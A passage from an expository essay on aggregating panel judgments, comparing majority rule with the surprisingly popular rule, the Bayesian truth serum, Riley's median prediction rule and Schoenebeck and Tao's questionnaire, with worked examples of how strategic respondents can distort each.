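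When Morgan and Stocken restrict the policymaker to two policies, they similarly find that a referendum always conveys some of what people know, whereas a poll may convey nothing. Levit and Malenko (2010), in *Non-binding Voting for Shareholder Proposals*, find the same contrast in companies, where managers can often ignore a proposal that a majority of shareholders supports. If managers' interests are too far from the shareholders', they learn nothing from a non-binding vote about what shareholders think. The threat that an activist investor will take over the board can help the vote convey information, but only if the activist's interests also conflict substantially with the shareholders'. Levit and Malenko also find cases in which a non-binding vote conveys more than a binding one, so shareholders might not always choose to make their votes binding.

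Adding respondents gradually undermines honesty when the policy is on a scale, but not when there are only two possible actions, because then an answer that matters changes the whole decision, however many people take part. Wong, Yang and Zhao (2024) report a result by Battaglini that if a large group can convey any information to an uncommitted decision maker, it can convey enough that the chance of a mistake goes to zero as the group grows. In the panel example, though, an organiser who accepts proposals with less than a one-in-seven chance of being good learns nothing from the panel, whatever its size.

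A binding rule can stop a policymaker from acting on what the answers show. Heese describes a rule that permits a high policy only if more than 85% of people say yes, when even in the favourable case only about 60% have favourable evidence. If people answer more or less honestly, the policymaker can see that the high policy is right but isn't allowed to choose it. A binding rule can also force the policymaker into the high range when a low policy is right, because respondents who think the policymaker is too cautious may say yes whatever their evidence, and there may be many of them.

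Heese recommends binding the policymaker as little as possible. An employer who is inclined to spend could promise not to spend the full $1 million on repairs unless a majority says yes, and otherwise choose freely. If the answers carried no information, this employer would spend as much as the rule allowed, so a single answer could determine whether it spent $1 million or the next amount down. Respondents therefore have a reason to use their evidence, and the employer can learn from the count when choosing among the permitted budgets. If respondents coordinate poorly, the worst outcome is that the top amount is ruled out, which is a small loss if the employer can still spend $990,000. Heese proves that in large groups this kind of rule gives the policymaker the best guaranteed result of any in the class studied, and that with closely spaced options every equilibrium comes close to what full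 information would achieve. The basic model assumes that everyone would agree on the best policy if they knew the facts, but the result also holds for some groups whose members would still disagree.

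## Asking respondents to predict other answers, and how stakes defeat it

An organiser who doesn't know how easily a panel is impressed can't tell from the number of yes answers whether a proposal is good. Thirty yes answers out of 101 point to a good proposal on the example panel, but to a bad one on the more generous panel, where good proposals impress 90% of members and bad ones 60%.

The panellists may know, though, because they have judged other proposals together and have some idea of how hard their colleagues are to please. So the organiser can also ask each of them what percentage of the other panellists will say yes. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose choosing yes if the actual share of yes answers is higher than the average prediction, and no if it is lower. They call the chosen answer the *surprisingly popular* answer.

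One of their test questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Prelec (2019), in *"Truth serum" mechanisms for survey research*, reports that 67% of respondents said yes, but on average they predicted that 77% would. Yes was less popular than predicted, so the rule correctly picks no (the capital is Harrisburg). When asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, 64% said yes and the average prediction was 59%, so the rule correctly picks yes. Majority rule picks yes both times, and so gets Pennsylvania wrong. People who know the capital is Harrisburg also know that many others don't, so they expect to be outnumbered. Most people who think it is Philadelphia don't suspect they could be wrong, and expect nearly everyone to agree with them.

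### Why the comparison works

The argument assumes that respondents answer honestly, reason by Bayes' rule and know how their group tends to answer. Let g be the share of people who say yes when yes is the right answer, and b the share who say yes when it is wrong, with g larger than b. On the example panel, g is 40% and b is 10%. A respondent who thinks that yes is right with probability π should predict that the share of yes answers will be

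π × g + (1 − π) × b.

This is a weighted average of g and b, so it lies strictly between them unless the respondent is certain. The average of everyone's predictions therefore also lies between g and b. In a very large group, the actual share of yes answers is g if yes is right, which is above the average prediction, and b if yes is wrong, which is below it, so the rule works in both cases.

Schoenebeck and Tao (2021), in *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting*, give a compact version of this proof and also show that people who say yes predict more yes answers than people who say no do. The assumption that g is larger than b is weak, because it only requires an honest yes to be evidence that yes is right. By Bayes' rule, one honest yes multiplies the odds that yes is right by g/b. On the panel, that factor is 40% divided by 10%, so one honest yes raises the odds from 1:1 to 4:1.

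The rule amounts to a cut-off that adjusts itself. Suppose that people who say yes predict a share y on average, people who say no predict a share z, and the actual share of yes answers is x. Then yes wins if

x > x × y + (1 − x) × z,

which is the same as

x > z / (1 − y + z).

Impressed panellists think a proposal is 80% likely to be good, so they predict 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34% support. The others think it is 40% likely to be good and predict 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 10% = 22%. The cut-off is 0.22 / 0.88, or 25%. On the generous panel, the predictions are 78% and 66%, and the formula gives a cut-off of 75%. The organiser gets a good cut-off for each panel without knowing anything about either. With 101 honest panellists who are hard to impress, the rule is right more than 99.9% of the time, compared with 51% for majority rule.

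Asking people how confident they are is less reliable. Averaging the panellists' probabilities and comparing the result with 50% worked earlier, but only because good and bad proposals were equally likely. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions to which two-thirds of people say yes and are 67% sure, while one-third say no and are 83% sure. The average probability of yes is exactly 50% for both questions, but the right answer is no to the first and yes to the second.

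If the other answer had been right, 95% of people would have said yes to the first question, but only 17% to the second. People's predictions reflect this difference. They expect between 71% and 86% yes answers to the first question and between 25% and 50% to the second, so the actual 67% on each is lower than predicted for the first and higher for the second. Prelec and colleagues prove that no method based only on votes and confidence can always find the right answer, however many people take part.

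### Three honest panellists

Riley works through the rule for a panel of three, using the same 34% and 22% predictions.

| Yes answers | Actual support | Average prediction | Surprisingly popular rule | Majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 22% | Reject | Reject |
| 1 | 33% | 26% | Accept | Reject |
| 2 | 67% | 30% | Accept | Accept |
| 3 | 100% | 34% | Accept | Accept |

A good proposal now fails only if it impresses nobody, so the panel accepts it with probability 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. The panel rejects a bad proposal with probability 0.9³, or 73%. Good and bad proposals are equally likely, so the panel is right about 76% of the time (Riley rounds this down to 0.75), compared with 66% under majority rule. However, the panel now accepts 27% of bad proposals instead of 3%.

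### Experiments with people who had nothing at stake

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule in several settings. Three groups of between 32 and 51 people at MIT and Princeton answered 50 questions about state capitals. Another 39 people, recruited online, judged whether 80 trivia statements were true. Twenty-five dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions from a set of 80 photographs. Twenty art professionals and 20 MIT graduate students judged whether each of 90 twentieth-century artworks was worth more than $30,000.

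The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority rule across 490 items, counting each question once for every group that answered it. On the items with recorded confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence. The improvement over majority rule was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for trivia.

The average predictions help explain the difference. The last column below shows the result of putting them into the cut-off formula. It is only a rough guide, because predictions varied from item to item.

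| Question | Predicted yes share, by people who said yes | Predicted yes share, by people who said no | Implied cut-off for yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this city the state capital? | 73% | 49% | 64% |
| Is this trivia statement true? | 59% | 45% | 52% |
| Is this lesion malignant? | 79% | 34% | 62% |
| Is this artwork worth over $30,000? (students) | 46% | 22% | 29% |
| Is this artwork worth over $30,000? (professionals) | 53% | 14% | 23% |

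A cut-off of 52% is almost majority rule, so the trivia predictions seldom overturned a majority, even though the researchers had chosen the statements so that the majority would be wrong about half of them. People had little idea how others would answer. Their average predictions fell between 40% and 60% for 81% of the statements, and if everyone predicts 50%, the rule is the same as majority rule.

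The art professionals were much like the example panel. Expensive works are rare, so someone who doesn't recognise a piece sensibly guesses low. A majority vote then counts this shared knowledge again for every voter. The average professional had a 30% chance of calling a $100,000 work expensive, but the majority called it expensive only 10% of the time. Prelec and colleagues estimate that their rule lowered the support needed to call a work expensive from 50% to about 25%.

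These results are encouraging, but the 490 items are less evidence than they seem, because three groups answered the same capitals questions and two judged the same artworks. The rule can also fail when respondents are honest but know too little about one another. A reader's comment on Overcoming Bias' *Surprising Popularity* gives the example of asking whether homeopathy cures cancer. Suppose 10% of people believe it does and correctly predict 10% support, while the other 90% have never met a believer and predict 3%. The average prediction is 3.7%, so yes is surprisingly popular. The proof doesn't cover this case, because it assumes people know how many would say yes if the answer were no.

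Respondents in the experiments also had no reason to care which answer the rule picked. Some received a flat fee and some could earn a bonus for accuracy. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that on a controversial topic, a respondent might help an answer win by predicting less support for it than they really expect.

### What happens when the panellists care

Suppose each of the three panellists wants the organiser to accept the proposal if it impressed them and reject it otherwise. A prediction affects the decision only by raising or lowering the average prediction, which actual support has to beat. A supporter therefore does best to predict 0% support, and an opponent 100%, whatever they expect.

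If a share x of the panel says yes, the average prediction becomes

x × 0 + (1 − x) × 1 = 1 − x.

The proposal passes if x is greater than 1 − x, that is, if x is greater than ½, so Riley's calculation turns the rule back into majority rule. With one supporter among three, support is 33% and the average "prediction" is 67%. With two supporters, support is 67% and the average "prediction" is 33%. The second question has become another way of voting, and the panel is again right 66% of the time.

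A few strategic panellists can be enough. On a panel of three with one supporter, a single opponent who predicts 100% raises the average from 26% to 52% and blocks the proposal. Larger panels hold out for longer. In a very large one, a good proposal gets 40% support against an honest average prediction of 26.8%. If a share s of each side switches to extreme predictions, the average rises to

26.8% + 33.2% × s,

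so the good proposal fails once about 40% of the panel are strategic. If only opponents do this, about 17% of the panel can block it.

People whose stake is unrelated to their opinion can use the same trick. The commuter who wants to move to the new site would call the old building unsafe and predict that nobody else will.

### A veto through the truth serum score

Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, from 2004, also asks for an answer and a prediction. It gives each respondent a score, which an organiser can use as the basis for a payment. With natural logarithms, the score is the sum of two parts:

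- The *information score* is ln(actual share who gave the respondent's answer / average prediction of that share). It is high for surprisingly popular answers. The average here is a geometric mean, which a single tiny prediction can pull down a long way.
- The *prediction score* adds up, over yes and no, actual share × ln(respondent's prediction / actual share). It is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

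If everyone in a very large group is honest, those who put the most probability on the truth get the highest scores. This suggests choosing whichever answer has the higher average score among the people who gave it. But the theory assumes, as Prelec notes, that respondents care only about their score, and someone who cares about the decision may be happy to get a terrible one.

Riley points out that scores have no lower limit, so one respondent can make an answer lose even if everyone else is honest. The respondent does this by giving that answer and dragging down its average score. Suppose a good proposal impresses four members of a panel of ten. One opponent switches to yes and predicts that only 0.1% of answers will be no.

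| What panellists do | Average score, yes | Average score, no | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answer honestly (4 yes, 6 no) | 0.42 | −0.28 | Accept |
| One opponent says yes and predicts 0.1% noes | −0.10 | 0.10 | Reject |

The saboteur gets a score of about −2.3, which lowers the average for yes. The saboteur's prediction also lowers the geometric mean for no, so the noes look surprisingly popular and their scores go up. This requires at least one other person to say no. The formula allows this even on a panel of 101, where the saboteur would have to put the share of noes at about one in nine trillion.

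An organiser could accept only predictions between 1% and 99%. The lone saboteur on the panel of ten would then narrow the gap between the two averages without reversing it. Such limits reduce the damage one person can do, but they don't make honesty the best choice.

### What Riley's theorem rules out

A different formula might use predictions without rewarding false ones. Riley looks for one that involves no payments and imposes these conditions:

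- Respondents want the decision to match their own opinion, whatever the others turn out to think.
- The rule is anonymous and neutral, like majority rule. Neutrality now covers predictions as well, so a prediction of 30% becomes 70% when everyone swaps yes for no.
- The rule is *robustly incentive compatible*. If the others report honestly, an honest report is best for the respondent under every belief about them that fits the respondent's own prediction.

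A panellist who predicts that 50% of two colleagues will say yes might be sure that the two will disagree, or might be sure that they will agree but think yes and no equally likely. The last condition requires honesty to be the best choice in both cases.

Strategyproofness would require even more and would immediately rule out using predictions. Two supporters with different predictions want the same decision, so if one prediction did more to bring it about, both would report that one. An ordinary equilibrium requires less than Riley does, because honesty has to be best only for the beliefs respondents actually hold in that equilibrium.

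Riley proves that if a rule meets his conditions and always gives a definite decision except in a tie, it agrees with majority rule whenever all the predictions lie strictly between 0% and 100%. The proof is easiest to follow with three panellists. Suppose two say yes and each predicts 50%, which is correct because one of their two colleagues says yes and the other says no. The third says no and predicts some percentage q. Assume the rule rejects the proposal, against the majority.

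1. Each of the two supporters could have been certain that these would be the reports. They want acceptance, so if honesty is best, no other prediction of theirs can produce it. The rule must therefore still reject if both of them predict 0%.
2. Replace one supporter with an opponent who predicts 50%, which is correct because the other two disagree. This opponent could get a rejection by copying the supporter's report, so the honest report must also lead to rejection.
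3. Change the original opponent's prediction from q to 50%, which is now correct. By the same reasoning, the rule still rejects. The panel now has one supporter who predicts 0% and two opponents who predict 50%.
4. Swap yes and no. By neutrality, the rule accepts when two supporters predict 50% and one opponent predicts 100%.
5. That opponent could have been certain of these reports and wants a rejection, so no other prediction, including q, can produce one. The rule must therefore accept the reports that it was assumed to reject.

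This contradiction shows that a two-to-one majority wins if its members predict correctly. By neutrality, two opponents who each predict 50% defeat a lone supporter, whatever the supporter predicts.

The result also holds for other predictions. A supporter who predicts 34% might think there is a 68% chance that the other two will disagree with each other and a 32% chance that both will say no. If both say no, and each predicts 50%, the proposal fails whatever the supporter predicts. If they disagree, a prediction of 50% gets it accepted. So an honest prediction of 34% must get it accepted too, or the supporter would be better off lying. Similar arguments apply to predictions above 50%, unanimous panels and larger groups.

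The argument does not apply to predictions of exactly 0% or 100%, because these do not allow for a mixture of possibilities. Someone who predicts 0% must be certain that nobody else will say yes. Riley gives a rule for three people that meets all his conditions and follows the majority except in cases such as when all three say yes and predict 0%. The rule is of little practical use, since it departs from the majority only when someone's prediction had ruled out the answers actually given.

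For the example panel, the theorem means that no definite rule of this kind can do better than majority rule.

### Decisions by lottery

A rule that sets a probability of acceptance has finer control. It can reward an accurate prediction with slightly better odds of the decision that the respondent wants. As a simple illustration, suppose that a supporter who predicts a share p adds

c × (p × x − p² / 2)

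to the probability of acceptance, where x is the actual share of yes answers among the others and c is a small constant. A supporter who expects x to be 34% on average does best to predict 34%, which adds about 0.058 × c. Predicting 0% adds nothing. Accurate opponents lower the probability in the same way.

Riley proves that every randomised rule that meets his conditions starts with a probability based on the count of yes answers, adds a score for each supporter's prediction and subtracts a score for each opponent's. He then uses a computer to search for the starting probabilities and scores that lead to the fewest errors, averaged over many combinations of g and b.

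The best rules Riley found gave predictions no weight. Using predictions means leaving some decisions partly to chance, and the information they provide apparently doesn't make up for that. But majority rule wasn't always best. In one case, Riley assumed that the same answer tends to get the majority whether or not it is right, and that the organiser doesn't know which answer that is. The best rule then was to follow large majorities and toss a coin when support was close to 50%. He writes in his abstract that rules of this kind "cannot be more accurate than the majority", which is true of definite decisions but not of this coin-tossing rule.

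This finding is a computation, unlike the theorem about definite decisions. Riley approximated the possible scoring formulas with a limited number of line segments and jumps, and assumed a particular pattern of noise in people's predictions. His search started from many different points but could have missed the best rule. The result is fairly convincing because it held for different panel sizes and different assumptions about g and b, but it doesn't prove that predictions are useless under all other assumptions.

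### Which condition to give up

The simplest way round the theorem is to drop neutrality and accept any proposal with more than 25% support, but then the organiser has to know which way the panel is biased. In Riley's debate between Harvard students and prison inmates, requiring a unanimous vote for Harvard would correct a bias towards Harvard but worsen a bias towards the inmates. The teams could also reasonably object to unequal standards.

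If the survey weren't anonymous, the organiser could take predictions from outsiders with no stake and yes/no answers from the panel. An outsider who knows how hard the panel is to impress, but hasn't seen the proposal, should predict 25% support. This is the same cut-off that the surprisingly popular rule reaches with honest panellists. The panellists can't influence this cut-off, so they have no reason to answer falsely. However, it is hard to find people who know the panel that well and don't care what it decides.

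An organiser could also require only an ordinary equilibrium instead of Riley's robust condition. In a large and perfectly Bayesian panel, all supporters predict 34% and all opponents predict 22%, so the organiser could discard any prediction that nobody else on the same side shares. A single false prediction then has no effect, so honesty is an equilibrium. This equilibrium is fragile because respondents lose nothing by lying, two people can agree on the same lie, and real predictions vary even among people on the same side.

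Schoenebeck and Tao relax both this condition and the assumption about what people want. Their respondents include contingent voters, who want the right decision even if it goes against their first impression. Under their rule, which uses predictions, honest reports are an approximate strong equilibrium. But respondents have to know how reliable the evidence is and how many people of each type are taking part, and Schoenebeck and Tao prove that their guarantee is impossible if respondents don't know the number of each type. Deng and colleagues get a similar result for voters who want opposite things once they know the facts, if the larger group is large enough. Han and colleagues showed that contingent voters can also reach the right decision under majority rule without predictions, but many of them then have to vote against their own evidence.

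Riley's rules don't use payments, so adding them is another possible solution. In *Eliciting Informed Preferences*, Camara, Immorlica and Lucier (2025) combine majority rule with a bet. Before voting, each person predicts the margin of the vote, and the organiser pays generously for accuracy. Voters who don't know which option is better for them, but suspect that others are in the same position, can predict the margin better by finding out. The group almost always makes the efficient choice in favourable equilibria, and in every equilibrium it does at least about as well as someone who picks the option that looked better beforehand.

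This guarantee assumes that the organiser can spend unlimited money and that people can learn their own preferences with finite effort. If the example panellists could find out whether a proposal was really good, a large enough bonus might persuade them to do so, and their opinions would no longer lean towards no. If they can never learn more than their first impression, the bet does not correct the lean, because a majority still decides.

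Riley drops the requirement that honesty be best for everyone. He proposes a rule based on the median prediction. This rule is the same as majority rule when all respondents are strategic, and it makes fewer mistakes on average when enough of them are honest.

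## Two decision rules that limit the effect of strategic answers

Riley's theorem covers rules under which nobody has a reason to lie. But some people who have a reason to lie tell the truth anyway, so an organiser might accept a rule that people can manipulate if the manipulation does little harm.

Riley's *median prediction rule* asks for a yes or no and a prediction of the share of yes answers, as the surprisingly popular rule does. It accepts a proposal if

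share of yes answers + λ × (½ − median prediction) > ½,

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the organiser chooses in advance. This is the same as requiring the share of yes answers to be above

(1 − λ) × 50% + λ × median prediction.

The cut-off is therefore a weighted average of 50% and the median prediction. If λ is 0, the rule is majority rule, and if λ is 1, the cut-off is the median prediction.

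On the example panel, impressed panellists predict 34% support and the others predict 22%. Most panellists are unimpressed even by a good proposal, so the median prediction is 22%. With λ at 0.8, the cut-off is 27.6%, which lies between the 10% support that a bad proposal gets and the 40% that a good one gets. If 101 panellists answer honestly, the rule is right about 99.8% of the time. On the more generous panel, where good proposals impress 90% and bad ones 60%, the median prediction is 78% and the cut-off is 72.4%, which again lies between the two levels of support.

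If all panellists are strategic, supporters predict 0% and opponents predict 100%, as they do under the surprisingly popular rule. If supporters are in the majority, the median prediction is 0%, the cut-off is at most 50%, and the proposal passes. If opponents are in the majority, the median is 100%, the cut-off is at least 50%, and the proposal fails. So the rule gives the same result as majority rule, whatever the weight.

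### How many strategic respondents it takes

The surprisingly popular rule fails with fewer strategic respondents than a rule that uses the median prediction, because it uses the average, which every extreme prediction moves. In a median, a supporter's prediction of 0% and an opponent's prediction of 100% cancel out because they are at opposite ends of the ordered list.

Suppose that a share x of the panel says yes and a share s of each side is strategic. Strategic supporters then make up s × x of the panel, and strategic opponents make up s × (1 − x). Honest predictions lie strictly between 0% and 100%, so the median is 0% only if

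s × x > ½,

and 100% only if

s × (1 − x) > ½.

Only the larger side can do this, and neither side can if the panel is evenly split. For a good proposal on the example panel, x is 40%, so the median reaches 100% only when more than 0.5 / 0.6, or 83%, of panellists are strategic.

The median can move before that, from one honest prediction to the other. In a very large panel with λ at 0.8, a good proposal fares as follows:

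| Strategic share of each side | Median prediction | Cut-off | Good proposal, with 40% support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 22% | 27.6% | Accepted |
| 50% to 83% | 34% | 37.2% | Accepted |
| Above 83% | 100% | 90% | Rejected |

The panel rejects bad proposals in every case. Under the surprisingly popular rule, a good proposal fails once about 40% of the panel answer strategically, or about 17% if only opponents do. Under the median prediction rule, if only opponents answer strategically, they have to make up half of the panel to defeat a good proposal.

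Smaller panels are more likely to reject good proposals by chance. In the middle row, support exceeds the cut-off by less than three percentage points, so a panel of 101 would reject roughly a quarter of good proposals by chance alone.

Using the median also adds errors when the panel doesn't lean either way. Suppose good proposals impress 65% of panellists and bad ones 35%. Impressed panellists then predict 54.5% support and the others 45.5%. If 52 out of 101 honest panellists say yes, the median prediction is 54.5%, the cut-off is 53.6%, and the proposal fails despite having majority support. If only 49 say yes, the median drops to 45.5% and the proposal passes. Votes this close are rare on such a panel, but deciding them this way raises the error rate from about 0.1% under majority rule to about 0.9%.

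### Simulated error rates

An organiser who doesn't know which way a panel leans cares about the average over many kinds of panel. Riley estimated this average by computer, treating all pairs of percentages in which good proposals impress more people than bad ones as equally likely. He also added noise to people's predictions.

Majority rule is wrong about 25% of the time in this set-up. In half of all such pairs, both percentages are on the same side of 50%, so a large majority gives the same answer whatever the truth is, and that answer is wrong half the time. In the other half of the pairs, majority rule is nearly always right.

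Riley reports that the median prediction rule makes 25% to 50% fewer mistakes than majority rule when half of the respondents are strategic and the rest are honest. If majority rule got 25% of decisions wrong, the median prediction rule would get about 12.5% to 19% wrong. As the strategic share approaches 100%, the two rules agree more often and the median prediction rule loses its advantage. Riley tested groups of 15 and 100 with 0%, 25%, 50% and 90% of respondents strategic. The median prediction rule was more accurate on average than majority rule in every case, unless λ was too small to change any decision.

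The best weight was about 0.7 to 0.8 when everyone was honest, and higher when more people were strategic. It was about 0.95 for groups of 50 in which half the respondents were strategic. A lower weight pulls the cut-off towards 50%, which guards against poor predictions but can leave the cut-off too high for a very harsh panel. If good proposals impress only 20% of a large panel and bad ones 10%, the median prediction is about 15%. A weight of 0.8 then gives a cut-off of about 22%, so every proposal fails. A weight of 0.95 gives a cut-off of 16.5%, so the good proposals pass and the bad ones fail.

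Riley also tried a variant that replaces the single median with the average of two medians, one among people who say yes and one among people who say no. With 50 sincere respondents and a weight of 0.9, this variant made the wrong decision about 13.5% of the time, compared with 25% for majority rule.

That figure doesn't account for strategic respondents, and the variant handles them less well. Strategic supporters can bring their group's median down to 0% if they outnumber the honest supporters, and strategic opponents can raise theirs to 100% in the same way. So once more than half of each side is strategic, the two medians cancel out and the variant becomes majority rule. If only opponents are strategic, 30% of the example panel can block a good proposal. The variant can also give people a reason to lie about their opinion. A supporter might say no and predict 0% because lowering the opponents'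 median helps the proposal more than adding a yes to the count.

Riley claims only that the median prediction rule is simple and robust, not that it is the best possible. I think its main weakness is that it protects the cut-off from strategic answers but not the count of yeses. His strategic respondents exaggerate their predictions but still give their honest opinion when they answer yes or no, whereas the commuter does not. A panel of such commuters would say yes to closing a sound building, and no cut-off based on predictions could recover what they really think of the beams.

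### A questionnaire for committed voters

Schoenebeck and Tao deal with the commuter by offering an answer that fits. Their running example is a university department deciding whether to hire someone. Some members want the candidate whatever the candidate's quality, perhaps because they work in the same field, and others are opposed for similar reasons. The rest are contingent voters, who want to hire a good candidate and turn down a bad one. After interviewing the candidate, each member picks one of four statements:

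- I definitely want to accept, whatever my colleagues think.
- I definitely want to reject, whatever my colleagues think.
- I am more inclined to accept than I was before the interview.
- I am more inclined to reject than I was before the interview.

Members who pick either of the last two also predict what percentage of the department will pick one of the two "accept" statements. The organiser then does the following:

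1. Count both "accept" statements as yes and both "reject" statements as no.
2. Enter a prediction of 0% for everyone who definitely wants to accept, and 100% for everyone who definitely wants to reject.
3. Find the median of all the predictions.
4. Accept the candidate if the share of yes answers is above the median.

The published version adds that if more than half of the members are definite in the same direction, they get what they want. Step 4 already ensures this, since the median is then 0% or 100%.

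The words "than I was before" matter because the organiser wants each contingent voter's evidence, not their conclusion. Someone who gave a candidate a 10% chance of being good before the interview, and now gives 30%, would still vote against hiring, but the third statement records that the interview counted in the candidate's favour.

Apart from the questionnaire, this is the median prediction rule with λ at 1. It counts committed voters exactly as Riley's rule counts strategic voters who make extreme predictions, but here the organiser assigns those predictions. A committed supporter counts as a yes with the lowest possible prediction, and no other set of answers could help the candidate more. For committed voters, telling the truth is therefore never worse than lying, whatever the others do.

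Schoenebeck and Tao also describe a version that asks everyone for a prediction and leaves the answers unchanged. It treats people more evenly, and they thought it might be easier to explain, since committed supporters may be puzzled to see the organiser enter 0% on their behalf. However, committed voters then gain slightly by exaggerating.

### The example panel with committed voters

In a very large example panel, 20% always want to accept, 20% always want to reject, and 60% are contingent. As before, good proposals impress 40% of people and bad ones 10%.

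Impressed contingent voters expect 34% of the other contingent voters to be impressed too. They also know that 20% of the panel will say yes regardless, so they predict

20% + 0.6 × 34% = 40.4%.

Unimpressed contingent voters predict 20% + 0.6 × 22% = 33.2%. The only lower prediction is the committed supporters' 0%. These two groups together make up 56% of the panel for a good proposal and 74% for a bad one, so the median prediction is 33.2% in both cases.

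A good proposal gets 20% + 0.6 × 40% = 44% yes answers, and a bad one gets 20% + 0.6 × 10% = 26%. The rule accepts the good one and rejects the bad one. Majority rule rejects both if contingent voters follow their own evidence.

The contingent voters' predictions can be inexact, because any median between 26% and 44% gives the right decisions. The median falls in that range if fewer than half of these voters predict less than 26% and fewer than half predict more than 44%. Making such a rough prediction is much easier for voters than working out how often to vote against their own evidence under majority rule, which Schoenebeck and Tao consider too demanding for most of them.

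But some plausible mistakes fall outside this range. If contingent voters predict how many people the proposal will impress and forget to add the committed supporters, the median drops to 22%, and the panel accepts every proposal. If they have no idea and say 50%, the panel rejects every proposal. Anyone using the questionnaire would have to explain the second question clearly.

Schoenebeck and Tao extend the method to decisions that need a larger majority. For a two-thirds requirement, the organiser replaces the median with the prediction two-thirds of the way up the list. On this panel, that prediction is 40.4% for a good proposal and 33.2% for a bad one, so the decisions stay the same. These decisions meet the requirement, because 80% of the panel would want a good proposal if they knew it was good.

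### What the theorems guarantee

Schoenebeck and Tao prove that if everyone answers honestly, the rule produces the informed majority choice with a probability of at least

1 − 2 × exp(−2c²αT),

where T is the number of respondents, α is the share who are contingent, and c measures how clearly the evidence separates good from bad. To find c, list the share impressed by a bad proposal, the two predictions of that share, and the share impressed by a good proposal. On the example panel these are 10%, 22%, 34% and 40%. The smallest gap is six percentage points, and c is a third of it, or 0.02.

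With 60% contingent voters, the guarantee is 1 − 2 × exp(−0.00048T). This is below zero until T reaches about 1,400, so the theorem guarantees nothing for smaller panels. A guarantee of 99% requires about 11,000 respondents.

The rule itself does much better than the guarantee. Take a panel of 105 with 21 committed supporters, 21 committed opponents and 63 contingent voters. The share of yes answers has to be above 33.2%, which means at least 35 people. The committed supporters provide 21 of them, so the panel accepts a proposal if it impresses at least 14 of the 63 contingent voters. The binomial formula then gives the error rates directly. The following table does the same for two smaller panels with the same mix:

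| Panel size | Contingent voters who must be impressed | Good proposals accepted | Bad proposals rejected | Correct overall | Correct under majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 of 9 | 93% | 77% | 85% | 63% |
| 45 | 6 of 27 | 98% | 95% | 97% | 57% |
| 105 | 14 of 63 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 53% |

(The last column assumes that contingent voters follow their own evidence.)

The bound is weak because the proof requires the share of yes answers to stay within 1.2 percentage points of its expected value, although a deviation of up to seven points would do no harm.

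A second theorem says that honest answers are an approximate strong equilibrium. No group can change its answers so that all its members do at least as well as before and one of them gains more than

(2B² + 4B) × exp(−2c²αT),

where B is the highest payoff anyone can get, on a scale of whole numbers starting at 0. The permitted gain shrinks to zero as the panel grows. But if B is 3, the formula allows a gain of more than 3 on any panel with fewer than about 4,800 members, and nobody could gain that much anyway.

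Again, the actual incentives are much smaller. On the panel of 105, the ideal cut-off is 15 impressed contingent voters instead of 14. An impressed contingent voter who thinks carefully enough about being pivotal would therefore do better to claim to be unimpressed. But this lie would raise the panel's chance of a correct decision by less than 0.01 percentage points, so anyone who even mildly dislikes lying or doing the calculation will answer honestly.

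Strategic answers by groups are harder to rule out than those by individuals. Contingent voters have little to gain, because they already get the decision they want nearly every time. A group of committed supporters can't gain on its own, because the organiser already counts their answers in the most favourable way. The remaining possibility is a deal between supporters and opponents to get more bad proposals accepted in exchange for getting more good ones rejected.

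Schoenebeck and Tao exclude such deals by assuming that committed voters also care about quality. Suppose a supporter gains 3 when the panel accepts a good proposal and 1 when it accepts a bad one, while an opponent gains 1 when it rejects a good proposal and 3 when it rejects a bad one. If good and bad proposals are equally common, the supporter benefits from a deal only if the panel accepts more than three extra bad proposals for each extra good one it rejects. The opponent benefits only if the panel rejects more than three extra good proposals for each extra bad one it accepts. No deal can meet both conditions. The assumption seems reasonable for hiring, but it could fail where committed voters profit from poor quality, as a contractor might from a building that needs constant repairs.

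### When nobody knows how many voters are committed

Contingent voters could predict 33.2% or 40.4% only because they knew that 20% of the panel would say yes regardless. That assumption may be realistic in a university department, where everyone knows how many colleagues work in the candidate's field, but it usually isn't in a survey of strangers.

A moderate misjudgement can break the rule. Suppose everyone believes in the 20–60–20 mix, but 30% of the panel are actually committed supporters and only 50% are contingent. A bad proposal now gets 30% + 0.5 × 10% = 35% yes answers. The median prediction is still 33.2%, so the panel accepts every proposal.

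Changing the rule can't solve this in general. Schoenebeck and Tao prove that when respondents are unsure of the mix, there are cases in which no anonymous rule can get arbitrarily close to both perfect accuracy and a strong equilibrium in which people of the same type use the same strategy. This includes rules that use chance. The proof works through one case, in which only 2% of proposals are good. A good proposal impresses a sixth of contingent voters, and a bad one impresses none. The group is equally likely to be one of two kinds:

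- All its members are contingent.
- A third of its members are committed supporters, and the other two-thirds are contingent.

Suppose the proposal is bad and the group is of the second kind. Honest answers would show no impressed contingent voters, and the rule should reject the proposal. But the supporters can agree beforehand to pose as contingent voters and each toss a coin to decide whether to claim to be impressed. Supporters make up a third of the group, so about a sixth of the group now appears to be impressed. An honest group of the first kind would look the same if the proposal were good.

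The two situations differ slightly, because the number of impressed voters varies a little less with coin tosses. But in a large group, any rule's acceptance rates in the two situations differ by at most about 12 percentage points. A rule that is wrong no more than once in a thousand decisions overall has to accept at least 90% of good proposals in groups of the first kind. It must therefore accept at least 77% of the bad proposals that the supporters disguise, though it would have accepted hardly any of them if the supporters had been honest.

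If everyone knew that a third of the group were committed supporters, the disguise would fail, because a group with no declared supporters would have to be lying. The result also depends on the supporters acting together. One supporter who tossed a coin alone would achieve nothing, so strategic answers are less of a problem for an organiser who can keep respondents from coordinating.

### Why this doesn't contradict Riley

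Riley proved that no definite rule meeting his conditions can use ordinary predictions to improve on majority rule, but Schoenebeck and Tao's rule uses predictions and does improve on it. Their rule also treats all respondents the same and treats yes and no the same, as Riley requires. The two results rest on different assumptions about the respondents.

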